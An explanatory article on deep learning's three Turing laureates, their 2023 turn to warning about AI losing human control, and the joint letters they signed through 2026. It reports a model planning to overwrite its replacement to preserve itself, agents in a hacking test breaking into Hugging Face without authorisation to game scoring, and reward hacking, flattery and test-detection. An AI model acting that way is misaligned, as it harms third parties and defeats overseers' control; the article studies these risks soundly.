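# Deep learning's founders as public voices on AI policy since 2022

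## Who are the founders of deep learning, and where does their standing come from?

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI), including chatbots. It uses data to train neural networks, which are many layers of simple, connected calculating units, by adjusting the numbers inside them. All three worked on neural networks for decades while most of their colleagues thought the approach hopeless, and for most of that time few people outside computer science had heard of them.

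OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI could escape human control. LeCun said they were wrong. Governments, companies and newspapers have since had to decide how much weight to give each man's views, and the case for giving them any weight rests first on what the three men built.

### What a neural network is

In ordinary programming, a person writes out the steps. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019), which gives the Turing Award, uses the example of a cat to explain how deep learning differs. The programmer supplies images and the label "cat" instead of describing a cat, and a learning algorithm finds the patterns that connect the images to the label.

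A neural network stores those patterns. Each of its units, or "neurons" (they only loosely resemble brain cells), multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the total. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 that receives 0.9 and 0.2 computes 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. In one common design, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer might take in the brightness of pixels, and a high number from one neuron in the last layer might mean "cat". Two networks of the same shape can do entirely different jobs if their weights differ.

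Training finds the weights, which start out random. The algorithm feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. If the neuron above should have produced 1 instead of 0.25, its output needs to rise. Raising its first weight by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the output, while raising the second by 0.1 adds only 0.02, so the algorithm changes the first weight more. It repeats this with millions or billions of examples.

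A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first trained by the same procedure to predict the next word of a text. An extract from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Much of the later argument about safety starts from the fact that people write the training program but not the system it produces. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which Nobel Prize Outreach recorded in December 2024, Hinton objects to calling these systems computer programs and adds that we don't know exactly how they will work.

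### What each of the three contributed

The word "deep" refers to the layers, which matter because a single neuron can't do some simple tasks. For example, no single neuron can switch on only when two inputs, each either 0 or 1, are the same. A neuron multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds a constant *c*, and switches on when the total is positive. To be on for (0,0) and (1,1), it needs *c* > 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* > 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* must be positive. To stay off for (1,0) and (0,1), it needs *a* + *c* ≤ 0 and *b* + *c* ≤ 0, so *a* + *b* + 2*c* can't be positive. With a layer in between, one neuron can detect "both 1", another can detect "both 0", and a third can add their outputs.

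Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers, set out limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Hinton arrived in Edinburgh as a graduate student in 1972. In an oral history recorded for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, he remembers the other students telling him that the book had proved neural networks to be nonsense. The book had not proved this about deeper networks, but nobody had a good way to train those, because the data show what the last layer should produce but not what a neuron in the middle should do.

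Backpropagation deals with this by measuring the error at the output and working backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much each weight contributed. One backward pass gives a correction for every weight, whereas testing the weights separately would take a run for each. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that networks trained this way form useful internal representations of their data. Hinton's other famous result came in 2012, when his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built the image-recognition network now called AlexNet, "with my help", as he puts it in the Edinburgh interview. According to ACM, it almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, a test of recognising objects in photographs. AlexNet used dropout, which randomly switches off about half of the neurons during training so that the network performs better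 on new images.

LeCun's main contribution is the convolutional network, a design suited to images. An edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture, so the network applies one small set of weights across the whole image instead of learning a separate edge detector for each spot. LeCun trained the first such system on handwritten digits in the late 1980s, and banks later used his work to read cheques. He also proposed an early version of backpropagation and, with Léon Bottou, a modular way of building networks that, according to ACM, is used in all modern deep-learning software.

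Bengio worked on sequences and language. His paper "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", which ACM dates to 2000, represents each word as a long list of numbers that the network learns. Words with similar uses end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about "cat" applies in part to "dog". Hinton had been advocating a version of this idea since the early 1980s. Bengio's group later introduced a form of attention for machine translation. For each word it produces, the network calculates how relevant every word of the original is and draws most on the relevant ones. The transformer, the design under nearly all current language models, uses attention throughout. It has a built-in way to compare two lists of numbers for similarity. Hinton points out to his Edinburgh interviewers that the single-layer networks of 1969 couldn't perform this operation.

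The word "founders" overstates some of what the three laureates did. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for a widely used network design called long short-term memory, has argued for years that they cite one another and pass over the people who came first. The record largely supports him on backpropagation. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and Glyphsignal's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an online encyclopaedia entry, quotes Hinton as saying of Rumelhart's part that "it's his invention". ACM credits the 1986 paper with demonstrating what the algorithm could do, not with inventing it. It is harder to say whether the prize should have gone to other people, because showing that a neglected method works is also a contribution, and arguably the one that changed the field.

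Others besides these three have standing to speak. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Fei-Fei Li led the creation of ImageNet, the picture collection used to demonstrate AlexNet's performance. Andrew Ng helped start Google's deep-learning team and taught the subject to a huge online audience. Richard Sutton did foundational work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Sutskever worked on AlexNet before co-founding OpenAI. All five count as pioneers, and, like the laureates, they disagree about the risks.

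### How a minority programme won

Hinton's doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just given up on neural networks and spent much of their time together trying to talk Hinton out of them. The rival approach, symbolic AI, represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Hinton kept promising to switch if he couldn't get results in six months, then asking for another six. He had little computing power, since about 40 researchers shared a machine with 64 kilobytes of memory.

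Critics also argued on theoretical grounds that training, which gradually reduces a network's error, would get stuck in the first dip it reached, where the error was still far above its minimum. Hinton complains that people believed this for years without checking. When researchers did check, such dips turned out to be rare, and bigger networks had less trouble than small ones. LeCun said in *Neural Net Worth* (Communications of the ACM, June 2019) that experiments convinced people in the end, "not theorems".

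Canada funded some of the founders' work in the years before deep learning succeeded. Hinton moved there in 1987, partly because CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, offered him a fellowship. In 2004 he, Bengio and others persuaded the institute to fund a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Ng were among its early members (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Its first summer school, in 2005, took 28 people. The community was small enough for chance meetings to matter. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, later Apple's director of AI research, told The Logic that he was working at a Toronto bank that year when he ran into Hinton on the street, and Hinton invited him to his office to see "something really cool".

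CIFAR has an obvious interest in telling the story this way. Its money kept a group of believers in neural networks together, but it didn't make the networks work. Hinton credits larger datasets and faster processors for that, and ACM likewise stresses the availability of graphics chips. The first sign of success came in speech recognition in 2009, when two of Hinton's students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, slightly beat a technique that others had refined over many years. By 2012 Google had the result running on Android phones. AlexNet followed that same year, and many researchers who had ignored neural networks switched to them.

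### Prizes, students and a nickname

ACM announced the Turing Award on 27 March 2019. The citation credits the three with conceptual and engineering advances that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Hinton took the award as a sign that computer scientists had accepted that "this stuff isn't crazy", as he says in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. The $1 million prize had financial support from Google, where Hinton was then a vice-president.

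In October 2024, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield of Princeton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) explains how their work connects. Hopfield's network stores a pattern by setting its weights so that the pattern has a low "energy", a quantity borrowed from physics. Given a damaged image, the network updates its units one by one to lower the energy until it reaches the most similar stored image. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton invented with Terrence Sejnowski, adds probability by making low-energy states more likely. Training adjusts the weights until the states the machine tends to produce resemble the examples it was given. It can then generate new examples.

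Boltzmann machines are a slightly odd basis for a Nobel Prize. Hinton calls them "a great idea that never worked that well", describes himself as really a psychologist, and suspected a prank when he got the call from Stockholm. In the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says the prize "will make people take me more seriously" about AI risk. Neither the Turing nor the Nobel citation concerns forecasting or risk.

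Among researchers, the founders' standing probably depends less on the prizes than on citations and students. Bengio and Hinton are among the most cited living scientists in any discipline. Hinton has supervised more than 30 doctoral students, according to the University of Toronto's *Six degrees of separation*, and LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in his group. Hinton's former students include Sutskever at OpenAI, Salakhutdinov at Apple and Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere and appears in the University of Toronto's *From AI to Atari*. His criticism of the industry therefore often applies to people he trained.

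The public knows Hinton by a nickname whose inventor is hard to trace. *Six degrees of separation*, which dates from when OpenAI was a non-profit with 60 researchers, reports that people called him the "godfather of deep learning". McBride, Mouallem and Semeniuk (2018), in *Canada’s AI explosion*, wrote of three "founding fathers". On the day of the Turing announcement, Bloomberg News ran the headline *Canadian artificial intelligence 'godfathers' win Turing Award* (2019), and within a week Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I*, was treating "godfathers of deep learning" as the trio's established name. "Godfather of AI" extends the claim from one method to the whole field. For most of Hinton's career, "AI" meant the symbolic approach, and he tried unsuccessfully to stop people from using the word for neural networks, but funders and politicians preferred it.

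### Industry and policy before 2022

By 2019 all three had ties to companies. Google had bought DNNresearch, a firm Hinton founded with Krizhevsky and Sutskever, within months of AlexNet's win. Hinton worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook and remained a professor at New York University. Bengio stayed closest to academia, as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, but he had also co-founded the company Element AI and advised Microsoft.

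Some of their early policy work promoted the field. In 2016 Hinton was one of the experts who advised the Canadian government on its national AI strategy, which supported institutes in Edmonton, Montreal (Mila) and Toronto (the Vector Institute). Hinton became the Vector Institute's chief scientific adviser. Their public worries at the time were about what people might do with AI. Hinton and Bengio both signed open letters against autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2018 a group that included Bengio issued the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of principles for advancing the technology. LeCun told Communications of the ACM that governments could use AI to track people and that companies might ignore bias in their algorithms. He had co-founded the Partnership on AI, in which companies and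 non-profits study the technology's social effects.

The later dispute is about a different subject and has its own terms. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic harm to humanity's future. Each can occur without the others, though people often confuse them. A terrorist who used AI to design a pandemic virus could pose an existential risk even if every AI system involved stayed under human control. People could also lose control of a system well short of superintelligence, then regain it after some damage. Hinton's and Bengio's gravest warnings concern a case that combines all three, in which people build an AI much smarter than themselves, can't control it, and can't recover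 from the harm it does.

In 2019 none of the three talked as if superintelligence were near. LeCun said that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. Bengio thought it "might take a very long time" to reach even human-level AI. Hinton told Nobel Prize Outreach in 2024 that he had always assumed superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later.

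## Why did Hinton and Bengio begin to warn about AI in 2023?

Hinton and Bengio began to warn about AI in 2023 mainly because they decided that human-level AI could be much closer than they had thought. Both had expected it to be decades away or further, and both changed their minds within about six months of ChatGPT's release. The argument that very capable AI might be dangerous was older, and Bengio had already read a book-length version of it without changing course.

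### Bengio's winter and spring

Bengio gave his fullest account in an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it partly to answer the BBC, which had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never made that statement. He had told the BBC that the situation is emotionally hard for someone who has built a career and an identity around doing something useful.

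For most of his career, Bengio writes, his results were so far from human abilities that he didn't think about how anyone might misuse them. Then he reviewed a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which Stuart Russell argues that an AI smarter than people could be disastrous if its behaviour departs from what they intend. Bengio understood the argument but carried on as before. He thought that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, that society would benefit greatly along the way, and that measures such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons would be enough of an adjustment. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from the systems in his laboratory, so he found it hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it yet.

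When Bengio first tried ChatGPT, he looked for its failures and found some. He was researching "system 2" abilities, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning, and the chatbot's incoherent answers suggested that it was still far from having them. Within a month or two he was much more impressed. In *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, a TED talk, Bengio (2025) recalls playing with ChatGPT in January 2023 while his grandson played with old family toys. It had more or less mastered language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March, reasoned better still, probably because of more computing power and more or better data rather than a new design principle. Several of Bengio's own papers had argued that such systems were missing ingredients.

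Bengio had another reason, which came from his own research. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that he thought might supply the reasoning they lacked. If he was right, he could no longer assume that the gap would take decades to close. His new estimate for human-level AI was 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043, with 90% confidence. Part of his alarm therefore came from optimism about his own unfinished work, which outsiders had no good way to check. In September 2026, Bengio explained in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that companies had since trained models to write out a private "chain of thought" before answering, which at least looks like reasoning.

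He was also struck by how easily people could redirect a chatbot. A little extra training could make a harmless chatbot malicious, and a program called AutoGPT had turned a dialogue system into an agent that acted on the internet. He began to read the safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Three years later, Bengio was harder on himself. In October 2026 the newsletter Transformer published *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), his open letter to those companies' employees. In it he says that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". He couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes. He says that when ChatGPT came out, the "cognitive dissonance" became too much and he felt at that moment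 that he had no choice. His 2023 post describes a slower change of mind and is probably more accurate, since he wrote it within months of the events and TIME reported the same year that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

Another of his recollections is hard to reconcile with both. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), he says that in the early days "only a few nuts like me" were urging caution, but in the 2023 post he says it never crossed his mind that some knowledge could be dangerous. The 2023 account is less flattering to him, which is a reason to prefer it.

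Motivated reasoning can explain why a researcher missed a danger, but it can't show that the danger is real. Bengio's current beliefs are open to the same suspicion, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that raises money to reduce the risk. He conceded in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking. In June of that year, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Nobody seems to have convinced him, as he was still giving the warning in November 2026, in CBS News' *‘We’re racing towards huge dangers,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

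### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton's change became public on 1 May 2023, when the New York Times reported that he had left Google. On Twitter the same day, he denied that he had left in protest against the company, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly. He also gave his age, 75, as part of the reason.

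Hinton told the Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but that he obviously no longer thought so. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. He also told the Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, an interview for the Spectator, reports that Hinton had not slept properly for months. Hinton compared the situation to aliens having landed without anyone quite noticing, because they speak such good English.

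Hinton's warning did not come with a plan. In the Times he said that scientists shouldn't scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that two days later he told a conference that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because companies and countries compete. He wished he had a simple solution to push, but he had none. By November 2026 he had a proposal. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes his call for an authority modelled on the US drug regulator, to which companies would have to prove that a model does more good than harm before they release it.

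### Copies that share what they learn

Hinton changed his position for a technical reason, which he presented in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May 2023. His abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), starts with two ways of building a machine that learns.

An ordinary digital computer keeps software separate from hardware. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it lets the same model run identically on any number of machines. Analogue hardware uses far less power and, much like a brain, exploits the physical quirks of one particular device. What the device learns therefore works only on that device. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Another device can acquire the knowledge only by learning to imitate the first device's outputs, a slow process roughly like teaching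 in a school.

Digital copies of a model can share what they learn more quickly. For example, a weight might be 0.50 in two copies. Training on medical papers would raise it by 0.04 in the first copy, and training on court judgments would lower it by 0.01 in the second. The average change is +0.015, so both copies set the weight to 0.515 and continue from there. Once they have done this for every weight, each copy has learned something from both sets of texts while reading only one. Thousands of copies can do the same with thousands of sets.

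People can't share what they learn by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and a connection strength from one would be useless in another. They have to talk instead, and Bengio puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits per second. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, which would take about 1,300 years to convey at that rate.

Hinton also writes in the abstract that digital machines can use backpropagation, the training method he is known for, and that it scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably" far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon" be much more intelligent than people. The Cambridge version ends there, but in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, an abstract for a later talk that year,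 Hinton (2023) adds that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control. He writes that the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants control. He thinks one upside is that digital machines, because they did not evolve, should be less prone to religion and war.

The first part of this argument is solid, since developers already train very large networks by pooling what many processors have learned. The step from knowledge to intelligence is weaker, and LeCun disputes it. A system that has read a thousand times as much as any person does not necessarily think better, and children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs. In the 2023 post, Bengio credits Hinton's lecture with explaining the digital advantage, but he also accepts that evolution gave brains some learning tricks that AI still lacks. According to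 Brown, Hinton answers that the models hold all that knowledge in far fewer connections than a brain has, and he suspects that their way of learning may be better than the brain's.

### Hinton's odds, and a mother and her baby

When CBS News asked Hinton in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He later estimated a 10% chance of an AI apocalypse within 30 years. By December 2024 he seemed to have raised his estimate, as ZME Science reported, because AI was progressing faster than he had expected and regulation wasn't keeping up.

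Hinton's percentages show how worried he is. Nobody can calculate such figures from past cases because, as Bengio points out in the 2023 post, people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

Hinton made a more checkable prediction in a Guardian interview in November 2026. He said that AI's "Chernobyl" could come that year or the next, according to 444's Hungarian report *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He meant something like a worldwide power cut or an attack that brings down the global payment system for a week, and he thought it might bring political leaders to their senses. He doesn't regard himself as a doomer and still thinks AI could do a great deal of good, though he conceded that people might have been better off never developing it. Later that month he repeated the warning to Kennedy (2026) for Channel 4 News, in *‘Godfather’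 of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, and returned to the alien comparison he had used in 2023.

Hinton's main idea for keeping people safe from more intelligent AI comes from the one case he can think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. He was using the example by December 2024, when he noted that evolution had put a lot of work into giving the baby that control. In 2025 he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He had already expressed the hope behind this proposal in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, where he says that people may be able to keep AI caring more about them than about itself, then adds, "But maybe not."

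The proposal describes the goal an AI should have, but gives no method for instilling that goal or for checking that training has succeeded. The lack of such methods is why Hinton and Bengio are worried in the first place.

### From a harmless goal to a dangerous one

Whether a machine more intelligent than people would be dangerous also depends on its goals. Bengio laid out this part of the argument most formally in May 2023, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He begins with two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. The second is that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally overtake people because of technical advantages such as copying. If both hold, somebody could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own towards goals, since developers already know how to train systems to pursue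 them. Bengio calls such a system "potentially rogue" if its goals don't reliably include human well-being, because it could then do catastrophic harm.

Bengio argues that the simplest way for a rogue AI to arise is for someone to build one deliberately. Once a recipe is public, a single genocidal person with the means would be enough. A rogue AI could also arise without bad intentions, because almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to pursue certain subgoals. At the May 2023 conference, Hinton identified control as one such subgoal, since having more of it helps with nearly everything else.

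Staying switched on also helps an agent achieve its goal. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by finishing a task, and would finish it 90% of the time if it kept running. If there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off first, its chance of finishing drops to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Disabling the switch brings it back to 90%. This incentive arises even though the task doesn't mention the switch, and it is the same whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices. It affects behaviour only if the system can foresee the shutdown and act to prevent it, and if training hasn't made the drawbacks of interfering outweigh the benefits. Preventing interference through training therefore depends on whether developers can set a system's goals.

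Bengio doesn't think developers can reliably train an AI to do what people want, partly because a reward is only a stand-in for that goal. He compares this to a company told to maximise profit within the law, which may find loopholes or lobby to change the law. An AI might also get the reward directly, without doing the task. This failure is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever for electrical stimulation of the brain until they starved. In the University Affairs profile, he illustrates it with a tame grizzly bear that has become clever enough to leave its cage and take the fish its keepers were rewarding it with. Part of a chatbot's training rewards whatever human raters approve of, so a system can win approval by flattering or deceiving them.

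David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who once studied under Bengio, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He also argued that even a small error in a superintelligent system's goals could be fatal, because the system might take the resources people need to survive.

Bengio claims only that a rogue AI *could* exist, and his post establishes that the danger is possible but not how probable it is. To the objection that researchers may yet learn to align AI with human values, he replies that they haven't so far. By the time a rogue system appeared, people would have other powerful AI systems to help them, and he has less to say about whether those would be enough. That depends on whether attack turns out to be easier than defence.

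### What tests and incidents have added

The 2023 warnings were about machines that nobody had built. Bengio wrote in May of that year that AI systems capable of escaping human control did not exist, and that language models had "little or no agency". By his TED talk in April 2025, AI's growing agency worried him more than anything else about the technology, and he cited a study which found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months.

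He also described a test of self-preservation in which a model's inputs included the information that a new version would replace it. In its chain of thought, the model then planned to overwrite the new version with its own code and weights. The experiment shows that a model can produce such a plan when the threat is plain, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

The cause of the behaviour is also unclear. In the September 2026 post, Bengio gives two possible mechanisms. One is the subgoal argument, that staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal. The other is that models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of characters who don't want to die. If imitation is the main cause, developers might reduce the problem by changing the training text. If the subgoal is the main cause, the problem should grow as systems get better at pursuing goals. Bengio expects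 the second but presents both as hypotheses.

In February 2026 Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, 2026). He was referring to early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, a model's ability to recognise its circumstances. Situational awareness makes the other two harder to measure, because a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it.

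In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, without anyone's authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

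This is close to what Bengio had described in 2023. The agents were trying to earn a score, and breaking into another company was a means of doing so. "People like me have been expecting this for a long time," Bengio says in The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. In September OpenAI disclosed six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

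The break-in is good evidence that agents will take harmful steps nobody asked for when those steps serve a goal. It is much weaker evidence that agents will seek survival or power over people, which these agents don't seem to have been after. OpenAI moved to contain them once it worked out what had happened. In the Guardian interview, Hinton compared the break-in to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, which wrecked a reactor and served as a warning. His and Bengio's gravest scenario depends most on the premise that a system will be so far beyond people that they can't recover, and that premise is still a forecast.

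### Why earlier warnings had moved so few

Russell made the same argument in 2023 as in 2019, and hardly anyone prominent in deep learning had acted on it in between. Krueger's testimony gives one possible explanation. He discovered deep learning in 2012 through Hinton's online lectures, decided that it might produce superintelligence within a few decades, and went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He hoped the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that nobody was really thinking about the risk. He told the committee that for most of his time in the field, the risk of extinction was "a taboo topic", and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

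Krueger has campaigned on the subject for over a decade, so he isn't neutral. But Bengio makes much the same point in the University Affairs profile, saying that many people were worried but kept quiet for fear of what others would think of them.

Fear doesn't explain Bengio's own case, though. By 2019 he had a Turing Award and little to lose, and by his own account he wasn't hiding a worry. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and content to leave it to them. His timeline explains more, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, while Krueger expected superintelligence within a few decades and was already alarmed. Arguments about what a superhuman machine would do weren't going to persuade someone who thought he would never see one, especially if accepting them meant he should stop doing work he loved.

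The field's scientific habits probably mattered too. In the 2023 post, Bengio borrows a story from the physicist Leo Szilard about his 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi over how to treat the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi put at about 10%. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Most AI researchers were trained to be conservative in Fermi's sense, but Russell was asking them to take precautions as Szilard did.

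## What did the joint letters and statements ask for, and what came of them?

Hinton and Bengio have set out most of the precautions they want in texts they signed with others. Six of these drew wide attention between March 2023 and September 2026. Bengio signed all six, Hinton five and LeCun none. Nobody has carried out the general pause or the bans the signatories called for. The closest anyone came was in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after their own systems had broken into other companies' computers.

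The first joint letter was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement about extinction, announced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) then set out a full policy programme. In 2025 Bengio and Hinton demanded international limits on AI by signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and a ban on superintelligence by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. In September 2026 they co-wrote a paper on what might happen if AI took over AI research, which HotNews.ro covered in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

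| Text | Date | Request | Addressee | Pioneers who signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI laboratories; failing them, governments | Bengio, Russell, Hopfield, Andrew Barto | No general pause |
| One-sentence statement, Center for AI Safety | 30 May 2023 | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" | Nobody in particular | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sutskever, Barto | No specific act to carry out |
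| Policy paper, Bengio and colleagues | Preprint October 2023; *Science*, 20 May 2024 | A third of AI research budgets for safety; licensing; power to halt development; "if-then" commitments | Companies, public funders, governments | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Some voluntary commitments; no sign of the spending target |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | 22 September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hopfield | No agreement in sight in November 2026 |
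| Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular | Hinton, Bengio | No prohibition |
| Intelligence-explosion paper, as told by HotNews.ro | 28 September 2026 | Compulsory reporting on automated research, means of limiting its pace, emergency plans | Governments | Hinton, Bengio | No agreed limit on pace by mid-November 2026 |

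### A pause that hardly anyone expected

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover every important developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI work could continue. The letter contains no definition of "more powerful" and no method for one company to check that another had stopped.

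Bengio's name came first and Russell's second. Hopfield, Elon Musk and Andrew Barto, who is known for his early work on reinforcement learning, also signed. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes the head of Stability AI and a few researchers at Google DeepMind, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Hinton, who still worked for Google, isn't on it either. In May he called it naive to expect companies to stop.

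It was unclear at first who had signed the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), somebody shared it on social media before the planned release, and people maliciously added false names. The institute said it had since improved its checks, and it counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories what they had hoped for. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses they could find and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, some through online questionnaires, and spoke to 21 people.

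Hardly any of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed would expect one. They disagreed more about whether a pause was a good idea. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

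They signed because they wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. All of them thought development was going too fast, and none would have left AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Vardi and the MIT researcher Phillip Isola both mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons, while Barto insisted that regulation shouldn't inhibit research.

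The study was coursework without peer review, and about three-quarters of the people the students contacted didn't contribute. Its finding on expectations is still probably sound, because the answers were close to unanimous and came from people who had some reason to present their signatures as a serious demand. Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority didn't share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. That finding is weaker, because their questionnaires had no direct question about extinction and Bengio, who does fear it, isn't among the contributors they name.

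No leading laboratory paused. Signatories who had only wanted to raise the alarm were not very disappointed, since the letter had drawn the attention they wanted. But it also started a long public argument about a demand that few of them took literally, and some AI ethics researchers objected that the letter distracted people from harms already happening.

### One sentence, then a programme

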